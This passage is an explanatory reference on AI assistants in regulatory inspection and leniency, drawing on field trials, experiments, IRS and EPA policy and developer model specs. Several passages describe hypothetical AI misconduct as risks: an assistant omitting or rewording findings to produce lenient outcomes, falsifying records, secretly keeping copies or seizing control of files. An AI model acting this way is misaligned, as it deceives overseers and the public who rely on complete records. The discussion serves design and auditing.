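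The software drew a box around each patch that looked like manure and gave it a confidence score. It could not determine who had spread the manure or when, so it did not identify violations. In February and March 2023, the researchers sent its detections separately to the state's Department of Natural Resources and to the Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group.

The regulator received detections that scored above 0.5 and lay on fields where large farms may spread manure at other times of year. Staff in the central office looked at the images and passed on those that more likely than not showed manure. Regional specialists then visited the fields or contacted the farmers. The advocacy group sent 15 volunteers to check every detection it received, though they had to look from public roads.

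| | State regulator | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Detections received | 533 | 536 |
| Detections followed up | 123 | 383 |
| Field visible from the road | not applicable | 284 |
| Manure confirmed | 64 | 93 |

The totals are hard to compare because the two groups received detections chosen in different ways, but at the same confidence level they confirmed manure at similar rates. Both confirmed about 35% of detections that scored above 0.8, and fewer than 10% of those between 0.5 and 0.6. The software misidentified hedges, stands of trees and, in one case, new solar panels as manure.

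The regulator's screening removed many of these errors before anyone left the office. Staff compared the winter images with summer ones, which often showed that a dark shape on the snow was a row of shrubs or a building. More than half of the detections they passed on proved to be manure, compared with 12% of all the detections they received. Low-scoring detections that passed the screening were as likely to be real as high-scoring ones, which suggests that staff used their own judgement rather than simply repeating the software's ranking.

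Screening saved a lot of work. The volunteers spent 175 hours on 383 sites, or about 27 minutes each. At that pace, visiting all 533 of the regulator's detections would have taken about 240 hours, and visiting 123 would have taken 56.

How much manure the screening missed is uncertain. Rothbacher and colleagues counted a detection as false if staff rejected it, although the regulator never checked the rejected detections on the ground. The advocacy group's visits give some reason to doubt those rejections. Both organisations received 24 detections that only the group's volunteers followed up, and the volunteers found manure at 8 of them. Regulatory staff had presumably rejected most of the 24 after viewing the images.

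The specialists then had to decide whether the manure was illegal. Of the 64 cases they confirmed, only 11 were clear violations. The rules did not cover the other 53 (82%, according to Rothbacher and colleagues). In 27 of these, the farmer had reportedly spread the manure before February 1, and most of the rest came from smaller farms. Old satellite images supported the earlier date in at least 18 of the 27 cases. The other nine depend more on what farmers told the regulator, so it may have missed a few violations.

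If the software had sent a violation notice for each of the 533 detections, about 2% of the notices would have gone to farms the regulator found in violation. The specialists could use facts that no satellite recorded. One specialist saw that the manure on a field was solid and knew that the only large farm nearby produced liquid manure. Legal and illegal spreading looked much the same from above, so a higher confidence score would not have shown which was which.

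The two organisations disagreed about whether the tool was worth having. The regulator's staff thought it took too much work to find 11 illegal winter spreadings, although complaints from the public normally lead them to only one or two a year. They also worried about losing the trust of farmers who already tried to comply. They were more interested in repeating the exercise every three to five years, partly because it had started useful conversations about the rules. The advocacy group was keener to continue. It wanted to know how much manure farmers were spreading in winter, legally or not, and to press for tighter rules, so finding manure that was there legally also helped its case.

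Officials in Wisconsin clearly still used their own judgement, though the conditions were favourable. The regulator received 533 detections over two months, its specialists knew the farms, and the software did not suggest a response. The regulator's staff also began with a fairly definite question, whether a large farm had spread manure after February 1. Whether a violator deserves leniency is a more open question, and an assistant's opinion might influence the answer more.

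### Advice that officials want to hear

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, is well documented in aviation and medicine. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to look for it in government decisions. In the first, participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it.

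The second experiment produced the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An inspector with the same habit might accept a warning about an immigrant-owned workshop and question the same warning about a firm she likes. Her record would show that she sometimes overruled the software, which a supervisor could easily mistake for independent judgement.

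The third experiment, with civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade. Comparing trust in algorithms with trust in human experts also cannot rule out that people trust both too much.

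Dutch police officers preferred advice that matched what they already thought. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 officers short scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers chose one of two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one, with or without a short explanation. In the cash-machine robbery, for example, one place was near the highway, which officers had earlier said such robbers nearly always use. The system recommended either that place or the less obvious one.

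Officers' trust in advice that fitted their professional judgement averaged about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their trust in advice that went against it averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, but the effect of explanations was not statistically significant. Officers who trusted the advice more were somewhat more likely to follow it.

Officers studied by Selten and colleagues trusted recommendations more when they confirmed what the officers already thought. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only such recommendations, which is too strong, since average trust in unwelcome advice was still above the middle of the scale. But even a moderate preference matters for leniency. Suppose an inspector who usually warns and an inspector who usually fines both receive recommendations from the same assistant. If each tends to follow the ones that suit them, the assistant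 won't make them much more consistent with each other, and both can now cite its recommendations to support their decisions.

These experiments are more reassuring about automation bias than some working systems are. IRS employees let errors stand in penalty decisions they made with the Reasonable Cause Assistant, and many of Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong even when staff had taken some part. Part of the difference may be that the experiments presented officers with contrary evidence or let them draw on their own expertise. An IRS employee had to know that something was missing from the account and then look for it. She also had to explain overriding the program's conclusion, but not accepting it. Under those conditions, even an official who distrusts software can approve its mistakes. Selten and colleagues also point out that automation bias mostly appears in fields where people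 have used reliable systems for years, and a short experiment can't reproduce that experience.

### Inspectors who may ignore the score

Researchers plan to test how American environmental inspectors use such advice on the job. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2026), a project summary from a research network specialising in randomised trials, describes a model that predicts which facilities are likely to violate the Clean Air Act. The EPA asked for the model, and the researchers estimate that it could almost double the rate at which inspections detect violations. They propose to give inspectors its predictions in stages and compare those who have them with those still waiting.

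An estimate of what the model could achieve assumes inspectors will visit the plants it flags. They may not, perhaps because they distrust it or know that a high-scoring plant has closed its worst furnace. The trial has no results yet, but the researchers will survey and interview inspectors before and after it to see whether their beliefs and strategies change, and will use satellite data to look for effects on pollution.

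There is some reason to expect a benefit. According to J-PAL, an earlier machine-learning project with the EPA increased the detection of hazardous-waste violations by 82%, and the agency then extended it nationwide. The figure measures violations found, so it doesn't show how serious they were or how often inspectors departed from the model's suggestions. Norway's labour inspectorate, which has used machine learning for some years to sort workplaces into risk groups, would be a good place to study the same questions in workplace safety.

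If inspectors in the Clean Air Act trial follow the predictions closely, EPA will probably count that as success. That would be reasonable for choosing which plants to inspect, because an inspector who follows a bad score still sees the plant for herself and can conclude that nothing is wrong. Following recommended penalties as closely would be more troubling, because she may have no later chance to discover a mistake.

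### What the IRS manual requires

Tax officials often have no site to visit, so human review has to happen at a desk. In February 2026 the IRS (2026) added a section on AI governance to its internal manual. According to *What does an AI-driven IRS mean for small accounting firms?*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, the section establishes how "mandatory human review" fits into AI-assisted case selection.

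The manual's wording is looser. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer is audited or which parts of a return the audit covers. High-impact tools need testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained staff, a route for appeals and "additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". The list doesn't specify that a person must examine each return the software selects. An official could arguably meet the oversight requirement by supervising the system as a whole and checking a sample.

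The requirements also allow exceptions. The official responsible for a tool can conclude that it is not really high-impact, but must justify this in writing, and others can overrule the decision. The Treasury's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must certify each year that the waiver is still necessary.

A firmer rule applies to generative AI, the kind that could draft a letter to a taxpayer. Employees may not use its output in government business without "direct human review to confirm the veracity of the information". Valdez (2026), in *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy*, reports that the guidelines also warn employees against using it to make binding determinations. But the required review is for accuracy, so a reviewer could confirm every date and sum in a penalty letter without considering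 whether the taxpayer deserves the penalty.

### Seven minutes a case

Whether review involves any judgement depends heavily on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose an official has seven hours a day to review cases that an assistant has prepared, and needs 20 minutes per case to read the evidence, check the rule and consider the firm's explanation. The official can then properly review 21 cases a day.

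Now suppose the assistant sends 60 cases a day. If the official divides the time equally, each case gets seven minutes, which might be enough to read the summary and glance at a photograph. If the official gives 21 cases the full 20 minutes, the other 39 must be left in a backlog or approved unread. If the assistant is wrong in one case out of ten and the errors are spread evenly, there will be about six errors a day. Only about two of them will be among the 21 cases the official reviews fully, so the official will miss the other four even if careful review catches every error.

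Losing staff quickly makes this worse. Accounting Today, citing the Budget Lab at Yale, reports that the number of IRS revenue agents, who conduct complex audits, fell by 31% in early 2025. If the reviewing team in the example shrank by the same share and the assistant kept sending the same total number of cases, each remaining official would have about 87 cases a day and less than five minutes for each, though the agency could still truthfully report that a human reviewed every case.

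Sending the official fewer cases might solve this, though asking them to work faster won't. Suppose 45 of the 60 cases are late reports that a published waiver already covers, and the agency lets software apply the waiver where the law allows it. The remaining 15 cases need 300 minutes, which leaves the official two hours, enough to look properly at six of the waived cases and check whether the software is applying the waiver correctly.

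Wisconsin's regulator reduced its workload by screening flags instead, which is quicker but requires evidence that lets a reviewer tell good flags from bad ones at a glance. Summer images let reviewers see which flags were hedges, but there may be no similarly quick way to judge whether a manager's excuse is honest.

### More than a signature

Besides enough time, an official needs information that did not come from the assistant. The Wisconsin specialists could correct the software because they knew the farms, and an inspector who has visited the plating shop is in a similar position. A desk officer who sees only the assistant's summary can check whether its reasoning is consistent, but not whether it left out the shop's clean record. That officer needs the original photographs and filings, and a way to hear from the shop before the decision is final.

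Disagreeing with the AI should take no more effort than agreeing. If only overrides need a written reason, tired officials will override it less often. The agency could ask for one sentence of explanation in either case, although officials handling 60 cases a day would soon fall back on a stock phrase. Overriding the AI also exposes inspectors to blame. An inspector who ignores a high-risk warning before an accident will have to explain herself, while one who follows a mistaken recommendation can point to the software. Unless supervisors treat well-reasoned overrides as part of the job, inspectors have a strong incentive to follow the AI when it recommends harsher treatment.

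It might also help to have the inspector write down a provisional response before seeing the AI's recommendation. The police experiment suggests a drawback, which is that people who have already formed a view may look only for confirmation. But the agency would at least know when the advice had changed the inspector's mind, and the inspector could discuss the case with a colleague when the provisional response and the recommendation differed.

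None of this helps with cases that never reach the official. In Wisconsin, the researchers and the regulator chose the confidence threshold after a practice run, partly according to how many detections staff could handle. This was sensible, but they were also choosing which farms nobody would examine. Bovens and Zouridis saw this kind of choice passing to system designers. Even a regulator that defers to its inspectors on everything they see needs a named official to approve the threshold and someone to sometimes check what falls below it.

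## What should the assistant be told to do?

Someone has to decide what the assistant shows an inspector before she makes her own judgement. One assistant can flag, mirror and defer at different stages of the same case. At the finding stage, it can flag every breach. When it recommends a response, it can mirror the regulator's leniency, as long as it bases that leniency on a written enforcement policy and not on old case files. It can then defer to an official on the enforcement decision.

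The stages need different treatment because leniency has no proper role in a finding. Whether a drum had a label doesn't depend on how lenient the regulator wants to be with its owner. If the label was missing, the regulator may still have good reasons to respond leniently.

### A candidate specification

The five instructions below are this reference's own construction, and no regulator has adopted or tested them.

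- Report every finding to the inspector, with the rule, the evidence and your confidence. If the evidence doesn't settle whether there was a breach, explain what is missing.
- Recommend leniency only under a written policy. Name the policy and go through its conditions, giving the facts that meet or fail each one.
- State the facts that favour the firm or person facing enforcement, whether or not a policy mentions them.
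- If no policy covers the case, or two policies conflict, recommend nothing and send the case to an official with the power to decide it.
- Never leave out, reword or downgrade a finding to bring about a lenient result.

Reporting every finding protects the inspector's discretion but takes up her time, and an official with seven minutes for each case has little to spare. The assistant could save time by listing minor findings below the serious ones, one line each. A regulator that wants to drop a class of breach from reports altogether would have to amend the instruction openly.

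The assistant is told to state its confidence because the word "violation" alone doesn't show any doubt. A percentage may not help much, since findings given with 90% confidence can be wrong far more than one time in ten. An inspector who reads "No label in three photographs, far side not shown" knows what to check.

Requiring the assistant to base its recommendation on a named policy lets a supervisor check the recommendation against the policy's text. The drawback is that the assistant ignores what experienced inspectors know but have never written down, which seems to have been a lot in Gujarat. The inspector can still use that knowledge when she makes the decision, because the instruction applies only to the assistant.

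A more serious risk is that the assistant learns to find a policy to justify any decision. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders test their credit models for discrimination. When a model disadvantaged a protected group, some firms searched hard for a fairer one. Others mainly produced a document to justify the model to the regulator, and one engineer described institutions that wanted "a credible performance" of searching. Language models can easily write this sort of document. Requiring the assistant to list the conditions a case fails, as well as those it meets, partly guards against this.

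The duty to state facts favourable to the firm matters most when an official works from a desk and may see only the assistant's summary. But it could turn the assistant into an advocate for the firm, when the firm's workers and neighbours also have something at stake, so the report needs a separate section on who could get hurt. The favourable facts also need to be relevant, which would include a prompt repair but not the owner's charm.

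Sending uncovered cases to an official respects the laws that reserve discretion for people, and the common-law rule that someone must be willing to hear a new argument. If a regulator had few written policies, nearly every case would come back to its staff, and they would get no advice on the ones they find hardest. The regulator could at least count the referrals to decide which policies to write next. The instruction also keeps the specification from favouring severity, because it blocks both harsh and mild recommendations that have no policy behind them.

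Of these instructions, a humane inspector is most likely to resent the ban on hiding findings. Sometimes recording a breach triggers a penalty that nobody thinks fair, and the only way to show mercy is to leave the breach out. Florida's officers did something similar when they ticketed drivers for going nine miles an hour over the limit, though the drivers had gone faster. An officer who does this takes a personal risk and changes one driver's record. Software that did the same would falsify records throughout the agency, and the legislature would never find out that its penalty was too harsh.

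### The plating shop, field by field

Suppose the regulator's written policy is to give a firm a warning instead of a penalty if its report is no more than five days late and officials have confirmed no breach by it in the previous three years. The regulator has no policy on labels replaced during a visit. The assistant's report on the plating shop might then look like this.

| Field | Late report | Unlabelled drum |
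|---|---|---|
| Finding | Shop filed its waste report two days after the deadline | Drum of hazardous waste had no label when the inspector arrived |
| Evidence | Due date and filing record | Three photographs; the shop's waste log, which lists the drum as spent plating solution |
| Confidence | Very high | High, but no photograph shows the far side |
| Not known | Why the report was late | Whether the contents match the log and the new label |
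| Facts favouring the shop | No confirmed breach in three years; filed without a reminder | No confirmed breach in three years; employee added a label during the visit |
| Who could get hurt | Nobody identified | Firefighters who misjudge the contents |
| Policy | Late-report policy; meets both conditions | None applies |
| Recommendation | Warning | None; referred to the inspector |
| Enforcement decision | Blank | Blank |

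The inspector stood beside the drum, so she can probably settle the doubt about the far side from memory. She may need to check the new label against the waste log. If both are fine, she can close the matter by speaking to the owner, record her reason, and approve the warning for the late report. Where the law allows it, software could issue that warning without her.

Fixed fields also limit how much the assistant can influence an inspector through emphasis. It can't open with "unlabelled hazardous waste" and leave the clean record for the last line. But an entry such as "nobody identified" might mean that the assistant looked for people at risk and found none, or that it had no information about who lives nearby, and an inspector in a hurry could assume the first when the second is true.

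### Changing one fact

Now suppose that an inspector found another unlabelled drum at the shop fourteen months ago and confirmed the breach. The finding about this year's drum stays the same. But a clean record is no longer among the favourable facts, and the late report no longer qualifies for a warning, because the policy requires three years without a confirmed breach. Some officials would find it odd that an old drum affects how a late form is treated, and the assistant should leave that question to them. It reports which condition wasn't met and makes no recommendation, since failing to qualify for a waiver doesn't establish what the penalty should be.

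If this were a federal case, the EPA's Compliance First memorandum would also matter. In a footnote, Pritzlaff allows immediate formal enforcement against "knowing and repetitive noncompliance" that suggests a complete disregard of the law. The assistant can establish that the breach is a repeat and report that the shop received a warning last time, which is some evidence of knowledge. A person should decide whether two missing labels in fourteen months amount to disregard of the law, and most people would probably say no.

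Suppose instead that the shop has no earlier breach, but a family's drinking-water well is forty metres from the drum. The finding is again the same, and so is the shop's record. The assistant should list the well in the field for who could get hurt. Under a penalty matrix, the well might raise the official's rating of potential harm, but a missing label doesn't make a drum leak. An inspector who reads only "drinking-water well nearby" could easily overreact, so the assistant should give the distance and add that no photograph shows a leak. It should also move the unanswered question about the drum's contents to the top.

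The well doesn't affect the conditions of the late-report policy either, so the assistant would still recommend a warning for the delay. But an official might want to depart from the policy if, say, the late report was the first notice of a spill, so the assistant should mention the well in both columns.

In the last variation, the facts about the shop are the same as in the original case, but the inspector tells the assistant to leave out the drum. She could mean several things. If she wants the drum left out of the letter to the shop, the assistant should do as she asks, because choosing what to cite is her job and the letter doesn't claim to list everything she saw. If she means the finding is wrong because the drum had a label on its far side, the assistant should correct the finding and note that the correction came from her.

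If an inspector wants no trace of a breach that she and the assistant agree happened, the assistant should decline and tell her so. It can offer instead to record that she chose not to enforce, with a one-sentence reason such as "employee labelled the drum while I was there." She may know another way to delete the entry, and the assistant shouldn't try to take control of the files to stop her. But it shouldn't write an inspection report that reads as complete when it isn't, or pretend to comply while keeping a secret copy.

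### When the policy changes

Regulators change their minds about leniency, sometimes within months of an election. An assistant that learned from past cases would keep applying the old view until it had enough new cases to learn from. Settlements with the EPA used to include supplemental environmental projects, in which a violator agrees to do something useful for the environment. In December 2025, a memorandum from Pritzlaff barred these projects from all settlements until the agency issues further guidance. A model trained on earlier settlements would keep suggesting the projects. An assistant that works from written policies needs only the new text, which states that it covers all ongoing and future matters, and its date.

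Other parts of the memorandum are harder to turn into instructions. It requires a finding of violation to be "clear and unambiguous" and to follow the best reading of the law. This standard applies to what the EPA alleges against a firm, and it gives no reason to withhold doubtful findings from the agency's own inspector. A careless developer might still implement it by having the assistant suppress those findings, which would prevent staff from referring ambiguities to headquarters as the memorandum also requires.

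Small changes in wording matter here too. National Law Review's *Compliance First* (2025), a law firm's summary of the memorandum, describes staff elevating an issue when a facility raises a "credible" concern about interpretation. The memorandum doesn't use the word "credible", so an assistant working from the summary would screen out weak objections on its own authority.

Pritzlaff also tells staff to weigh five factors: law, evidence, analysis, effects on EPA programmes, and effects on stakeholders such as states and tribes. An assistant can set out the legal text and the evidence for a decision about the drum, but it has little basis for judging whether citing the drum would strain relations with a state agency. The EPA also planned a single document to define which violations call for formal enforcement, informal enforcement or a field warning, but told staff to follow current practice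 until it was ready. Until then, the assistant would have only part of a policy to read, so under the specification it would refer many cases to an official.

People disagree about whether the memorandum weakens enforcement overall. Former EPA officials told E&E News that the agency already put compliance first, and warned that the guidance could stall action against repeat offenders. The footnote on repeated breaches lets staff act, but only if they are willing to use it. An assistant that cites the footnote whenever a breach is a repeat would make staff less likely to forget it.

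Fair-lending supervision changed more sharply. American law forbids lenders to discriminate, and courts have consistently read the main credit statute to cover practices that disadvantage a protected group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. Federal examiners routinely visit lenders to check, and Black and colleagues found that fear of a bad examination drove firms' testing far more than fear of private lawsuits. Then the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which conducts many of these examinations, said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues think this essentially ended the bureau's review of unintentional discrimination. The bureau amended its formal regulation only afterwards.

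Their evidence on this point is an observation about a few documents. It doesn't measure what happened to borrowers, and their interviewees don't represent the whole industry. The sequence still helps show what an assistant should do. When the memo appeared, enforcement had changed but the regulation had not. An examiner's assistant that found a large gap in approval rates should have kept reporting it and noted that current policy recommended no action on statistics alone. Once the bureau amended the regulation, the assistant also had to change its account of what counts as a breach of that regulation, though the statute remained a separate question for the lawyers.

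A bureau that has lost interest in statistical disparities could also stop looking for them. The specification doesn't prevent this, because the duty to report covers only what the assistant finds during its assigned work. If the assistant looked beyond that work, software would be setting the agency's priorities.

### Whose policy?

The assistant should follow the policy of the body that the legislature entrusted with enforcement, provided that someone with authority issued that policy. In American hazardous-waste law that body is often a state, and a state inspector's assistant has no reason to apply an internal EPA memorandum. The assistant also should not follow one inspector's habits or its developer's idea of good regulation. It will therefore help carry out both lenient and strict policies as elections change them. This keeps a software company from choosing how strictly to enforce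 public law, though some people will see such deference as spineless.

Favouritism can be hard for an assistant to recognise. Suppose a district manager types "go easy on the Mill Street shop". The owner may be her cousin, or she may know that a flood closed the office last week. One rough test is whether she can state the instruction as a rule without naming the firm. The flood passes this test because the regulator would treat any flooded firm the same way. But the test can fail, because a dishonest manager can draft a rule that fits only her cousin, and a legitimate reason may be too unusual to arise again.

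The assistant doesn't need to guess the manager's motives. It can ask for her reason, look for a policy that covers it, and, if there is none, record the leniency as her decision, made without a recommendation. It should refuse to make up a justification. Her cousin's shop might still escape a penalty, but a supervisor reading the record would see that she made the decision and that no policy was cited for it.

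An instruction to ignore a statute can also mean different things. "Don't penalise missing labels this year" may be a lawful use of discretion, even if the statute uses the word "shall", and American courts would probably decline to hear a challenge. The assistant should follow that instruction, point out the statutory wording, and send the question to the agency's lawyers. It should refuse the instruction "Report that the drum had a label", because that would create a false record. It should also refuse to tell the shop that labels are now optional, because the law still requires them whether or not the regulator enforces it.

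In real disputes, lawful leniency may be hard to tell from improper favours. Environmental Defense Fund's *Behind closed doors, Trump EPA worked with White House to help polluters* alleges, citing emails the campaign group obtained, that the administration kept handing industrial sites "free passes to pollute". Such help could be lawful if a statute gave officials the power to grant it, and improper if they acted outside any such power. An assistant drafting the letters might receive the same instruction in either case. If it asked which legal power the letter relies on and cited that power in the draft, a later reader could at least check it.

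Agencies should also decide in advance where the assistant sends concerns about misconduct. An inspector general or another office outside the enforcement chain would be a sensible choice. If the manager whose order raised the concern also controls the assistant's settings, she can switch off any warning that would reach her superiors.

### What developers tell their models

A regulator will probably build its assistant on a general-purpose model already trained to behave as its developer thinks it should. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Under the January 2026 text, Claude should treat an organisation that deploys it roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, and extend less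 benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases.

The constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than most workplaces do. Claude shouldn't lie or create a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. That seems to rule out an inspection report that leaves out the drum without saying so. Claude may decline part of a task without giving reasons, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and not pass off deliberately weak work as its best. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes this passage on refusal and largely approves of it.

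Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* accepts that a model might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders once other options have run out. For now, though, it asks Claude to more or less rule this out unless someone has authorised it, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust the model's judgement and mistakes could do great damage. A regulator that wants Claude to report misconduct therefore has to authorise a channel. The document's web page says it is written for Anthropic's general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so an agency buying a specialised version should ask what applies.

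OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, the current version of which was announced on October 29, 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises its order of authority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A regulator that builds its own assistant would normally count as the developer and its inspectors as users, so the agency's rule about reporting every finding would outrank one inspector's request to omit the drum. This order of authority would offer less protection against an agency head who rewrote the rule.

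OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the public good on their own initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what's good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. The same argument supports letting an elected government's enforcement policy prevail over a developer's. A 2025 version of the Model Spec also told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example.

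The new version, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says a model may help people reflect on what they want, but should not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision". An assistant that mirrors inspectors' leniency by omitting the drum, because they usually forgive such things, makes this mistake. Even if its prediction is usually right, the inspector hasn't made the decision. Mowshowitz also reports that models should warn people about a mistake without overriding them, and should flag their disagreements with decisions about their own oversight.

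Neither document gives a regulator much help with the details of leniency. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A specification that discussed only bribery and favouring relatives would have the same problem. Both companies also concede that behaviour can fall short of the text. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced tests at OpenAI to measure how well models follow the Model Spec, but a regulator would need tests based on its own kinds of cases.

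### The latitude that remains

Some of a regulator's instructions will conflict, however carefully it writes them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, examines this problem in chatbot training. Developers often train a model by having people, or another model, choose the better of two answers based on principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Buyl and colleagues borrowed the idea of discretion from legal theory to describe the freedom that the person or model choosing has when the principles conflict or don't settle the matter.

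They measured it by having a language model work out which answer each principle favoured, then comparing the results with the judges' choices. If every relevant principle favours the same answer and the judge picks the other, the choice looks arbitrary. When two principles conflict, the choice shows which one the judge put first. From many such conflicts, they could work out an order of priority for the human judges and another for a model trained on their choices, and measure how much the two differed. They found that human judges sometimes chose against every relevant principle, and that trained models developed priorities of their own. These measurements depend on how accurately the language model interpreted each principle.

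Suppose, for example, that an inspection regulator tells its assistant both to favour quick correction and to deter repeat offenders, and the two aims conflict in 50 of its test cases. Inspectors put quick correction first in 40 of these cases, and the assistant does so in 20. Both are following the written policy, but the assistant is noticeably harsher, although nobody decided it should be. The candidate specification would send all 50 cases to an official.

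An assistant told to recommend leniency only when a policy covers the case must still judge whether the policy applies. For example, it may have to decide whether a label that an employee wrote by hand on masking tape counts as "corrected promptly". If it decides that the label counts, it recommends leniency. Otherwise, an official sees the case without a recommendation. The regulator could tell the assistant to refer doubtful readings to an official, but would then depend on it to identify which readings are doubtful.

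Some rules leave officials more discretion than others. In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare thousands of American local ordinances in pairs and pick which left more to officials' selective judgement. They then trained a smaller model to score any ordinance on that scale. A regulator could use a similar method to find the rules that most need a written policy. However, the scores reflect one model's reading of the wording, and a rule that seems to leave no choice may be one that inspectors have ignored for years.

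*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks to administrative law for ways to control a delegate that may know more than its supervisor. The paper is about using AI to help govern AI, for example in setting thresholds for safety tests, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. But its lessons come from the law that governs agencies, so they transfer to inspection fairly easily. One lesson is to delegate for a specific, limited purpose under a clear guiding principle, and to withhold some decisions from the delegate. The specification applies this lesson by letting the assistant recommend only what a policy supports and leaving the decision field blank.

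Caputo also draws on the rule that agencies must give their true reasons for a decision, not plausible ones they thought of later. This rule is hard to apply to a language model, because its written explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that research into models' inner workings and monitoring of their written reasoning will help. A regulator can partly avoid the problem in cases of routine leniency. If the late-report policy has two conditions and the filing records show that the shop meets both, the warning is justified however the model reached its answer. The problem remains when a condition calls for judgement, as with the masking tape.

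Caputo's last relevant lesson is that public participation gives an agency information it lacks and makes its decisions more legitimate. American agencies usually invite public comments on a proposed regulation before adopting it, but they often issue enforcement policies without doing so. A regulator could publish its assistant's instructions together with the leniency policies they refer to. Platers might explain why labels fall off drums in a damp workshop, and the local fire service might object to any waiver for a drum whose contents nobody has checked.

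## How can its severity and leniency be audited?

Someone has to check an assistant's work to find out how lenient it is in practice, because publishing its instructions shows only how lenient it is meant to be. Most of the usual ways of catching an agency's mistakes detect only those that are too harsh.

### Nobody appeals a warning

People complain when an agency treats them too harshly. HMRC, the UK tax authority, found this when it used ordinary data matching, not AI, to check child benefit claims against travel records. According to the UK National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the first rollout saved £60 million but suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. HMRC began improving the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging.

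Suppose the matching had instead cleared 8,000 people who were no longer entitled to the benefit. Few of them would have complained. HMRC would have kept paying them, and the only sign of the mistake might have been slightly lower savings than expected.

A plating shop can appeal against a fine it doesn't deserve. But if the assistant wrongly recommends a warning for an unlabelled drum of cyanide solution, the owner is relieved, the inspector has one less file to deal with, and the firefighters never hear about it. A regulator that judges its assistant by the number of appeals will therefore think well of a lenient one even if it makes more mistakes. Developers who keep adjusting the assistant in response to complaints will probably make it more lenient over time without intending to.

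### The non-enforcement record

Auditors can't review a decision that wasn't recorded. A non-enforcement record is a log entry showing that the regulator found a violation and took no action, or milder action than the rule allows, and giving the reason. The record for the plating shop's drum might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Drum of hazardous waste had no label; rule number; three photographs |
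| Status of finding | Confirmed by the inspector, who saw the far side |
| Most severe response available | Citation with a penalty |
| Actual response | Spoken warning |
| Reason | Employee labelled the drum during the visit; label matches the waste log |
| Policy relied on | None |
| Assistant's recommendation | None; referred to the inspector |
| Who decided | Inspector's name and the power she used |
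| Versions | Model, instructions and enforcement policy in use that day |
| What happened next | Blank until the shop's next visit or report |

The last field is easy to neglect, but without drivers' later records, nobody could have judged Florida's speeding discounts. A regulator that never fills it in can check whether its leniency followed the policy, but not whether the policy works.

Recording the assistant's recommendation separately from the official's decision lets an auditor count how often officials depart from the advice, and whether they are harsher or more lenient when they do. If inspectors reject 20% of recommended penalties but only 1% of recommended warnings, that could mean the assistant is too harsh, or that inspectors examine penalties carefully because firms contest them and approve warnings without reading them.

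Keeping records takes time, and an inspector who has to justify every lenient decision may find it easier to issue a citation. Software can fill in every field except the reason, and the regulator can ask for a one-sentence reason for penalties too. But the records will still omit breaches that nobody noticed or that the assistant left out of its report.

### Changing one fact at a time

An auditor can learn a lot by testing the assistant before looking at any real decisions. One method is to give it two copies of a case file that differ in a single fact the law treats as irrelevant, such as the owner's surname. The finding and the recommendation should be the same for both. The auditor should also submit some files twice unchanged, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

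Suppose an auditor tests 200 pairs that differ only in surname, one common English and one common Vietnamese. The recommendation differs in 12 pairs. It is harsher for the Vietnamese name in nine of these and for the English name in three. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time, so the auditor should test more pairs before alleging bias. A split of eleven to one would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Either way, 6% of the pairs got inconsistent advice for no good reason.

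An assistant that recommended a warning for everything would pass this test, so the auditor also needs pairs in which the answer should change. If the policy excuses reports up to five days late, one copy might describe a report five days late and the other a report six days late. Another pair might replace dirty rinse water with cyanide solution. Officials should write down the correct answers beforehand, since it is easy to find a justification for whatever the assistant recommends.

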